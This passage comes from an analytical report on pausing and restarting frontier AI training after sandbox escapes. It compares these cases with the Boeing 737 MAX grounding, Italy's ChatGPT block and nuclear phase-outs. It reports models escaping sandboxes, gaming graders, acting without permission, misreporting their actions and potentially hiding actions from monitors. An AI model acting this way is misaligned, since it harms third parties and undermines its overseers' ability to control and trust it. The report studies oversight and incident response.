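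Each activity had its own restart conditions. Anthropic asked outside testers to use sealed sandboxes by default, check them before every evaluation, state the limits of the exercise in the prompt and monitor the model live. It also asked them to confirm that each task has a solution, because a model given an impossible task often looks for another way to complete it. For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It adapted this classifier for reinforcement learning so that training would not reward the model for evading it.

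By August 31 Anthropic had resumed most RL, restarting the work it had checked. Some high-risk environments stayed shut until someone could review them by hand, and others until a better classifier was ready. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That statement is compatible with Anthropic's pause in RL if "a pause" means stopping all work on those models, but many readers would not have understood it that way.

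Nearly all of these measures are containment, which makes it harder for a model to do damage but does not remove its tendency to try. Anthropic had earlier attempted something closer to threat neutralization, after noticing in February that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was learning to fool its graders. It discarded three days of training, returned to a copy of the weights saved before the behaviour appeared, and changed the training environments that had taught the behaviour.

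In April Anthropic went further and froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could win by cheating, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before returning. Some faulty environments still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that these faults contributed to the break-ins.

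In a later assessment, Anthropic found no single root cause for the faulty reasoning behind the most serious incident, in which Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation. In a simulated version of that test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

The assessment also found a fourth break-in, from January, that the company's first search had missed. Anthropic has since given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wide access for an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks. The investigation may improve future safeguards, but Anthropic had already resumed testing before it announced the agreement.

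### The 23 days after OpenAI's restart

On September 20, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet, 23 days after the company restarted its largest training run. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

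The September incident casts doubt on the safeguards OpenAI introduced in August. OpenAI had designed its new network controls so that one compromised workload could not reach the internet by itself, but a configuration error was apparently enough to allow it. Either the controls had a gap or they did not yet cover that environment, which is quite possible because OpenAI had written in August that it had only "started implementing" the new requirements. The incident does not necessarily cast doubt on the decision to restart the run on August 28, since the model involved may have had nothing to do with that run.

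The incidents can also be read more favourably. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, while in September the model only used its access to query a public chatbot. Better monitoring may have kept the September failure from growing. But two incidents are too few to show a trend, and better monitoring also reveals small incidents that would previously have gone unnoticed.

The length of the gap says very little. Suppose that such incidents happen at random, on average once every m days. The chance of getting through 23 days without one is then

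exp(−23/m).

If m is 60, meaning a company's sandboxes fail every two months on average, the chance of going 23 days without a failure is about 0.68. A single gap of 23 days gives a 95% confidence range for m of about 6 days to about two and a half years. That range assumes a constant risk, but the models, the safeguards and the number of runs were all changing.

### How the September pause ended

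This time OpenAI tested its defences more aggressively, using teams of its own AI agents to attack its research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting misconfigured services and previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it found, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training and internal use on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI concluded the agents had found no easy way onto the internet that would also have hidden their activity from its monitoring.

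This is better evidence than a replay of old failures, because the agents were looking for new ones in the environment that OpenAI would use. But it does not rule out an escape route that is hard to exploit, or one that the monitors would notice only after the model had escaped.

OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, when training had already been running again for three weeks, so public criticism could not have influenced the decision. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had described weaknesses they found during a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the repairs. Outsiders were able to find serious flaws in the kind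 of monitoring that OpenAI's restarts relied on, but their review was separate from the September pause and does not show whether the October restart was safe.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the case for a safety case

In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company said was not among the models whose training it had paused. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. It was also more likely to press ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through further RL, so the cancellation was closer to Anthropic's February rollback than to a permanent shutdown.

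The cancellation is the clearest evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can stop a product, but the decision was probably easier than it looks. Chief executive Sam Altman described it as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have served users well, and GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old. It would be harder to cancel a model that customers badly want and that fails only a safety test.

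On September 29, two days before training resumed, OpenAI proposed a more demanding restart condition, the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used them for years, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them too. The developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, rather than just list completed repairs, and a critic can challenge each step of the argument.

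OpenAI's guidelines divide the work into alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers would remove tasks that reward cheating, use models from the current training run to attack the sandbox, and keep records that an agent cannot alter. They would also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a rate that would block further progress. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only RL training, so they would not have applied to the long-running model, which caused trouble during internal use.

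By November OpenAI had broadened its approach. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases, and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The committee should be less exposed to commercial pressure than the company's managers, but its oversight is still internal to OpenAI.

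*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause when it called for common industry standards. When a company decides for itself when to restart a system, each extra day of caution adds to that disadvantage, and the company cannot be sure that its rivals are being equally careful.

Anthropic announced a six-week delay of its own on November 30. Accounts differ on what it covers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delayed release, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) says that the delay applies to pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and that Anthropic decided on it independently of any security incident. Chief executive Dario Amodei said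 he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". His statement includes a date but no test that outsiders could apply.

### What the return of the Boeing 737 MAX required

In one aviation case, someone other than the manufacturer judged the repair. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Three days after the second crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft, as several other regulators had already done. It lifted the order 20 months later, on November 18, 2020.

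Investigators traced both crashes to a flight-control program called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

The FAA required changes to address this failure. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and cannot push harder than the pilots can pull back. Airlines also had to alter some wiring and train pilots in simulators. They had to test each aircraft's sensors and make a check flight before it carried passengers again.

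Boeing designed the repair but could not approve it. The FAA tested it, published the proposed requirements for public comment and made its own decision. In December 2019 it told Boeing that the company's timetable for returning the aircraft to service was unrealistic. European regulators conducted their own review and did not approve the aircraft until January 2021.

The FAA could delay Boeing's return for as long as it found the evidence inadequate, while METR and Redwood had no such power over OpenAI. This difference is more useful than the one between Boeing's 20 months and OpenAI's 11 days. Comparing the durations alone would be unfair because Boeing's customers had hundreds of aircraft to modify and thousands of pilots to train, whereas OpenAI could change its own computers directly. The Boeing crashes had also killed hundreds of people.

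### Why aircraft tests are firmer

An independent regulator would still need something reliable to measure. Aircraft certification requires that any failure that would destroy an airliner be extremely improbable, which regulators interpret as a chance of roughly one in a billion per flight hour. It also requires that no single failure be enough to destroy the aircraft. Engineers can often estimate whether a design meets this standard. For example, if two independent sensors each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour (an invented figure), the chance of both failing in that hour would be 1 in 10 billion.

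AI companies also use several layers of protection, but they cannot safely multiply the probabilities in this way, because one cause may defeat several layers at once. When Anthropic tested an offline monitor on the record of Mythos 5's break-in, the monitor also accepted the model's false claim that it was in a simulation, so this safeguard would have failed against the attack.

The MAX investigators could also trace a fault from a sensor through known instructions to the movement of the tail. A language model's behaviour comes from training, and nobody can yet trace it through the weights as precisely. A model can also behave differently because it recognises a test, which an aircraft cannot do. Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the company could not be sure how they would behave on the real internet.

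A regulator can apply firm tests and still make a bad decision. The FAA had certified the original MAX under these same standards, but it had relied heavily on Boeing employees to assess the design and had accepted Boeing's assumption that pilots would correct an MCAS failure within seconds. Fixing one fault also doesn't rule out others. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because bolts were missing, and the FAA grounded most MAX 9s for about three weeks.

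The months between the two crashes are a particularly useful warning for anyone judging an AI restart. After the first crash, the FAA sent pilots instructions for handling the fault and let the aircraft keep flying. In December 2018, an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a repair, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The aircraft kept carrying passengers until the second crash, more than four months after the first.

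## What does it cost to remove a system that people depend on?

Regulators left a dangerous system running after the first Boeing crash, and people died in the second. Removing a system can also do harm, which is called the dependence cost. People lose the service immediately, and they spend time and money switching to something else. If they have stopped practising the skills the system replaced, they may be unable to do the work themselves. Whatever they use instead may also cause harm for as long as they use it.

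Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT is a better test of the harm from removing a system than the Fable 5 suspension. ChatGPT had been available for four months, while customers had used Fable 5 for only three days. The block also cut off a whole country at once, while neighbouring countries kept access.

### Italy's ChatGPT block

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority moved against ChatGPT on privacy grounds, and OpenAI disabled access for users in Italy. OpenAI restored access on April 28, after addressing the authority's concerns. Economists treat the episode as a natural experiment, in which an outside event separates people into groups much as a researcher would. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they compare the change in Italians' output with the change over the same days in countries that kept the service, which cancels out anything that affected all the countries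 equally.

Three studies apply it to programmers on GitHub, a website that stores and shares code and records the time of every contribution. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported results while the block was still in force. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that paper with a larger analysis. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed programmers for much longer.

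| Study | Programmers | Compared with | Period | Main measure of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 | Austria, France | March 27 to April 11 | Whether a user published a finished version of some software that day |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before the block and four after | Whether a user did any productive work on GitHub that day |
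| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | 16 weeks | Number of contributions per week |

The early paper claims that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the block. That figure refers to programmers who listed an employer or other organization, about 2.4% of whom published a finished version, or "release", on a typical day. The block lowered that share by an estimated 1.2 percentage points, and the effect then disappeared. The standard error is large enough that the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 90%. Broader measures of output showed no clear change, and programmers who listed no organization showed no clear change on any measure.

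Workarounds probably explain the quick recovery. Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can disguise a user's location, jumped in Italy on the first working day of the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that the block raised the VPN share of searches by about 21 percentage points over that week. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where users are, rose by roughly 9%. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that programmers lost time setting up these tools and then carried on as before.

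Their later paper found no overall fall in output. Less experienced programmers (those with accounts created in 2017 or later) were about 10% more likely to do productive work in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced programmers did slightly worse on routine tasks such as resolving reported bugs. Kreitmeir and Raschky think the ChatGPT of the time often wrote code with errors that beginners could not spot, though they acknowledge that it may simply have distracted the beginners.

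The two papers' results conflict mainly because they measure different things. The first measures releases, a rare final step that a programmer can put off for two days while continuing to write code, whereas the second measures everyday work. The second also analyses programmers with and without an organization together. In both papers, the losses fell mainly on people with older accounts. But the second paper explicitly supersedes the first, so the 50% figure is no longer a valid estimate of the block's effect.

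Bonabi and colleagues contradict the later paper's findings on beginners. They estimate that output fell by 6.4% overall and by 15.2% among the quarter of programmers newest to GitHub, who had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. More experienced groups showed no significant fall. They argue that eight working days were too few to see these effects, but they estimate a 7.9% fall in the first week alone, so that cannot be the whole explanation. The choice of measure probably matters too. A programmer who drops from five contributions a day to three still counts as active in Kreitmeir and Raschky's main measure, but counts as less productive in Bonabi and colleagues' data.

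None of the studies could observe which programmers had used ChatGPT. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes this as a common weakness of natural experiments, which are realistic but rarely record how people carry out each task. The estimates therefore average regular users with people who had never used the chatbot, and regular users may have lost considerably more than these averages.

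All three studies are now out of date. In spring 2023, programmers typed questions into ChatGPT and copied the answers into their own work. The block left GitHub Copilot, a separate coding assistant, running. Today's agents can write and test code across a whole project, so removing them could stop work that nobody else is doing.

### Outages and trial withdrawals

More recent research has studied brief outages. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examined eight ChatGPT outages, lasting about two hours on average, during US stock market hours between February and August 2023. Trading volume fell by roughly 10%, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, a Singapore Management University account of the research. The fall began only about 30 minutes into an outage and was larger for companies with news that day, which suggests that investors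 were using ChatGPT to interpret information rather than to place orders. Professional investors cut back their trading more than small investors. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) found that small investors' trading volume was 5.6% lower during outages.

The drop in trading during an outage overstates the loss, since investors can trade later in the day. A more plausible harm is that share prices take longer to reflect new information, which is how *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* interprets price movements during outages. Both effects show that some people relied on the service within months of its launch.

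Outages have since become much more common. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026) reports that Ookla, which tracks internet services, counted six days in the first quarter of 2025 when complaints about one of four major AI apps exceeded ten times their usual level. It counted 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them involving Claude. Regular outages give customers a reason to keep an alternative ready, though many presumably just wait because they expect the service to return within hours.

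In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to work for four days without language models and record each moment when they wanted to use one. Waiting was again a common response, with some participants putting tasks off until the study ended. Others accepted lower standards in their writing, or worked overtime because they had underestimated how long a job would take without help. But several also understood their work better and felt that it was more their own, and two found that colleagues helped them more than the software had.

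Six of the ten participants were students, and all ten knew when the trial would end, so the study is weak evidence of how common these reactions are. It does identify a problem that short studies can easily miss. Postponing a task for four days does very little harm, but in a shutdown with no end date, the postponed tasks eventually fall due.

### How quickly do the losses shrink?

The total loss depends on how fast people adapt. In an invented example, a shutdown at first costs users $10 million a day, and the daily loss halves every 5 days as they find alternatives. Let L be the initial daily loss, h the number of days it takes to halve, and T the length of the shutdown in days. The total loss is

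L × (h / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h)),

where ln 2 is about 0.69. Over 18 days, the length of the Fable 5 suspension, the total is about $66 million. Without any adaptation it would be 18 × $10 million = $180 million.

The speed of adaptation can matter more than the length of the shutdown. If the daily loss halved every 20 days, an 18-day shutdown would cost about $134 million. If it halved every 5 days, even a permanent shutdown would cost only $72 million.

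That last figure is probably too low, because the formula assumes that users eventually adapt completely. If they can never replace 30% of what they lost, the 18-day total is about $100 million and keeps growing by at least $3 million a day. The formula also leaves out the cost of switching. A business that moves to another model may have to rewrite its instructions, test the results, check how the new supplier handles private data and retrain its staff. It may have to pay again to switch back.

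Bonabi and colleagues' weekly estimates put the loss of output in Italy at 7.9% in the first week of the block, 2.9% in the second, 0.7% in the third and 7.4% in the fourth. The first three weeks look like rapid adaptation, but the margins of error are wide enough that the loss may have been fairly steady throughout, or the recovery may have been real but temporary.

Users would fail to adapt if no other system could do the job, if the same order removed the alternatives too, or if everyone switched at once and the remaining suppliers ran out of computing power. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers prohibit VPNs and Tor on their networks, so workarounds are less useful to large organizations than to individuals. A hospital could hardly run a clinical service through a tool that hides its location from the supplier.

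### When users want one particular model

An equally capable substitute does not satisfy people who are attached to a particular system. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Many users objected so strongly that the company temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. When it announced in early 2026 that it would withdraw the model in February, protests resumed under the slogan "Keep4o". These were ordinary business decisions and ChatGPT stayed available, so the reactions help distinguish the effects of losing one model from those of losing the whole service.

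For some users, losing GPT-4o was like a bereavement. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes people who regarded GPT-4o as a unique individual and said it had comforted them through anxiety and depression. One had named the chatbot Rui and did not accept the new model as the same companion. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) records similar comments in Japanese and English from the days around the first switch. A Japanese user reported crying all morning. Others had more practical complaints, such as GPT-5 reasoning poorly or contradicting itself.

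An earlier change to Replika, an app that offers AI companions, produced the same kind of grief. In February 2023 its developer removed erotic role play, though the app still worked and the companions kept their names. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found that many users felt their companion had become someone else, and that this feeling predicted mourning.

Users may be angry about how a company withdraws a model as well as about losing it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts from the Keep4o movement by theme. About 15% concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o, and a similar share concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Almost 10% were about users' rights and the governance of AI. More notice or a longer transition might have prevented some of this anger, but neither is possible in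 an emergency shutdown.

The evidence comes mostly from people who chose to protest in public. It shows that some users suffered, but not how many, how badly or for how long. Protesters claimed that newer models were colder. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) found no earlier study that had measured this, and its own clinical assessment concluded that something other than empathy had changed. If that is right, some users were grieving for a familiar character rather than a lost ability. Their distress would be no less real, but a developer could not prevent it simply by making the replacement warmer.

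The same paper reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to emotions may lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. If an authority had to remove such a model because it was dangerous, the people most exposed to it could resist, and some of them might need support afterward.

### Can people still do the work themselves?

People can do a job without AI only if they still have the skill. Studies of "deskilling" test whether using AI makes people worse at a task after they lose access to it.

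The most relevant evidence on experienced professionals comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they still examined without AI.

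A drop of six percentage points is large for a screening test. But the study was observational, so it doesn't prove that AI caused the decline. Patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from the earlier patients, and the doctors' workload may have changed. The result is still a reason for hospitals to monitor how well doctors perform without AI.

Randomized experiments give stronger evidence of causation, though on simpler tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 online participants. In the first, some participants could ask GPT-5 for help with 12 fraction problems, then lost access without warning and had to solve three more alone. They solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had never had help solved 74% and skipped 11%.

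That gap was probably too large, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved too few of the practice problems. Weak participants could pass this filter only if they had AI to copy answers from. The second experiment corrected this by testing everyone before the AI was available. Among 585 people, those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. The difference in how often the two groups skipped problems was no longer statistically significant.

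How people used the AI seemed to matter. Participants who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who had no AI. However, participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) found that people who had used an AI assistant did no worse without it than people who had not used one. In the experiment, 1,174 adults in Argentina diagnosed and solved a business problem in writing, and some were randomly chosen to use an assistant built on GPT-4.1. The assistant greatly improved the answers, by 1.24 standard deviations for less educated participants and 0.83 for the more educated. Everyone then answered further questions without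 AI, and the less educated participants who had used the assistant did slightly better than those who had not, by 0.17 standard deviations.

Differences in design may explain why the experiments seem to conflict. Cruces and colleagues asked people to explain and recall the problem they had just worked on, and good AI answers could have helped them understand it. Liu and colleagues set new problems that required a skill participants had just had less practice in. Cruces and colleagues also paid for good performance, whereas participants in the fractions experiments had no financial reason to persist. A worker who loses an AI system during a shutdown faces new cases, as in the fractions test, but usually has a strong reason to try.

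Sessions of 15 or 20 minutes cannot show the effects of years of use. Practice may restore a skill that someone has forgotten, but not one they never learned. One participant in Oh and colleagues' trial had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT and did not think she could. If many new workers are in that position, the number of people able to do the work without AI will fall as older colleagues retire, even if nobody's existing skills decline.

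### When the replacement does harm

Electricity offers the best-documented examples of harm from a substitute. After the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident in March 2011, Japan stopped all its reactors and Germany decided to close its own. Both countries replaced much of that nuclear power with fossil fuels.

After the Fukushima accident, Japan stopped producing nuclear power and replaced it with imported fuel, which raised electricity prices by as much as 38% in some regions. Households used less electricity, and *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that deaths then rose in very cold weather, presumably because people heated their homes less. The paper estimated about 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which contain 28% of the population, and concluded that ending nuclear production had caused more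 deaths than the accident.

That conclusion depends on an assumption about the rest of the country. In a research brief, Neidell and colleagues put deaths caused by the evacuation at 1,232 and projected deaths from radiation at 130, a total of 1,362, which is slightly more than the toll they estimated for the cities. If people elsewhere reacted to higher prices the same way, the national toll would be about 4,600, but rural households may heat their homes differently. The Japanese government was also urging people to save electricity, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of prices. The journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), keeps the finding about cold weather, but its abstract no longer compares the deaths with those from the accident.

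The deaths in cold weather should be weighed against the benefit of the shutdown, which was a lower risk of future accidents. Comparing them with the accident's toll is the wrong way to judge the shutdown, because closing the other reactors could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. Most of that estimated toll also came from the response to the accident, because it was caused by the evacuation.

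Germany switched off eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and closed the last in April 2023. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha) used hourly data and machine learning to estimate how power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. It found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. The 2019 working paper put the cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from roughly 1,100 additional deaths a year caused by air pollution. The version published in 2022 lowers the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year and still attributes most of the cost to deaths.

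These estimates assume that Germany would have built the same amount of wind and solar power without the phase-out. If closing reactors increased the pressure to build renewables, as supporters of the policy argue, the true cost was lower. The total also depends on the value placed on a life, which works out at roughly $8 million in the 2019 figures. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that the benefits could exceed the costs only if nuclear accidents were far more likely or more expensive than usually estimated. Someone who gives special weight to avoiding a rare catastrophe could accept their figures and still support the closures.

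The comparison with AI holds where an essential service has to continue and the available substitute is worse. A hospital that loses a reliable diagnostic model might turn to an older one that misses more cases, or to staff with too little time. The comparison is weaker where people can simply go without, or where several good models remain. The harm from losing an AI model may also be much harder to detect. The German study used hourly records from power plants, but there are no comparable public records of which AI model each hospital used on a given day.

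## Does the danger end when one system is switched off?

An AI system can remain a source of danger after it is switched off. So can a nuclear reactor, though for different reasons. The three reactors that melted down at Fukushima Daiichi had already shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but their fuel was still producing heat, and the tsunami knocked out the power needed to cool it. With an AI system, whatever made it dangerous may still be there when it restarts. Someone else may be running a copy, or another system that can do the same things. Rivals may also use the interruption to gain ground while taking less care.

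### Removing the cause before lifting containment

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University recommends starting with containment, then neutralizing the threat, and only then lifting containment. Recovery repairs the damage from both the incident and the response. He wrote for extreme cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly, but the order makes sense for smaller incidents too.

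Containment usually works by taking away something the system needs, such as computers or a network connection, but this leaves the system unchanged. If responders restore the connection before they have dealt with the cause, the same system returns to the same conditions. Gruetzemacher says this "resets the clock". OpenAI's September incident, 23 days after its August restart, may be a mild example, although nobody has shown that it had the same cause as the July incident.

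How hard it is to remove the cause depends on the kind of incident. In an accidental loss of control, the danger comes from how systems interact or how heavily people rely on them, not from a system working against people. For example, many AI agents may react to each other faster than anyone can follow. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for these cases, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices plunge. Breaking the links between the systems stops the harmful interaction, and repairs may then be fairly simple. In an adversarial loss of control, a system deliberately undermines human control. People have to authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

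Responders who mistake an adversarial incident for an accident may reset too early, while those who make the opposite mistake may keep essential services off unnecessarily. Gruetzemacher admits that his framework does not explain how to tell the two apart. The problem also came up in four exercises at RAND, an American research organization, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*. Participants playing senior US officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to find out who or what had caused it.

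The cost of containment grows every day. Suppose, with invented figures, that containment costs $20 million a day and that the danger would cause $10 billion in harm if it returned. Another day is worth its cost only if it lowers the chance of that harm by at least 0.2 percentage points, which is $20 million divided by $10 billion. The chance falls only if investigators use the day to find or repair the cause, so a long containment without an effective investigation can be very expensive and leave the danger unchanged.

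### When containment has to be global

Containment is much harder if the system is no longer in one place. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses three drastic measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, against an AI that has spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe.

The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that exposing an area the size of the contiguous United States to strong pulses would take 50 to 100 detonations, and nobody can predict how much equipment they would disable. The pulses could also cripple the electricity grids that people need to survive, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike.

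Shutting down the global internet would be very difficult, both technically and logistically. The shutdown would probably be incomplete, because the internet has so many alternative routes, and it would still severely disrupt essential services. The remaining option is to use a specialised AI to fight the rogue one. This would do less collateral damage if it worked, but it is speculative, and people might lose control of the specialised AI as well.

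Vermeer concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable and that governments need to prevent such a situation and coordinate in advance. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, accepts measures this severe only when the incident threatens harm on at least the same scale as the measures.

Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, so his pessimism does not apply to a system running on computers that the authorities can identify. This is a good reason to act before a dangerous system spreads, though unfortunately that means acting while the evidence is still weak.

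### How much time does removing one model buy?

Containing one model, even perfectly, does not affect other developers' models. A government that removes a closed model gains at most the time until someone offers the same ability without the same controls. The best available guide to that time is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

In the latest estimate, published in *Open-weight models* on October 16, 2026, the research organization Epoch AI found that open-weight models lag the frontier in cyber abilities by six to seven months. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated a lag of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organizations use different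 tests, so the figures do not show that the lag grew between July and October.

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The simulated network had no active defenders, so neither result shows what the models could do against a well-protected company.

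Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones in general ability by an average of four months in the first five months of 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up once the closed model was no longer clearly better. Requiring the open model to score higher raises the lag to six months. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers sometimes withhold their best models. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

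The delay from removing a model also depends on how old the model is. With a lag of six and a half months, removing a new model delays access to its abilities by up to that long, but removing one that came out four months ago causes a delay of only two and a half months. If the lag holds, an open-weight model with the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 should appear around December 2026 or January 2027. The 18-day suspension in June covered less than a tenth of the lag. It caused no delay for the particular behaviour that Amazon reported if Anthropic was right that weaker models could already match it.

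These are rough estimates. A closed competitor could offer the same ability sooner. Withdrawing a model could also lengthen the lag if other developers had been training their own models on its answers. AISI warns that it cannot predict from its results whether open models will match the unusually large jump in cyber ability it saw in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April.

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, so removing a system is more useful if they spend that time fixing vulnerable software. Switching to another model can help defenders as well as attackers. In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

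An attacker who moves from a hosted model to an open-weight one escapes the developer's monitoring. The safeguards on the open models barely hindered AISI's tests. A long run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Cutting off a determined attacker's access to a hosted model can therefore leave the danger almost as large and much harder to detect.

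### What happened after police shut down criminal services

Police have taken many criminal services offline, and researchers have measured how quickly the activity returned. ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2019), in *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, used Bitcoin transactions to follow the users of 24 illegal online markets, most selling drugs, after unexpected closures. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied "booters", websites that charge a few dollars a month to flood a target with traffic until it goes offline. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) reviews research on botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals use to send spam or spread malicious software.

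| Intervention | Immediate effect | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 24 drug and other illegal markets closed, 2011–2019 (ElBahrawy and colleagues) | Total trade fell | Trade recovered in nine days on average, with a median of three |
| 49 booter addresses seized, December 2022 (Vu and colleagues) | Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% | Over half the sites returned, typically within a day, and attacks recovered within about six weeks |
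| 13 more booter addresses seized, May 2023 (Vu and colleagues) | Little change in attacks | Every site returned, typically within two days |
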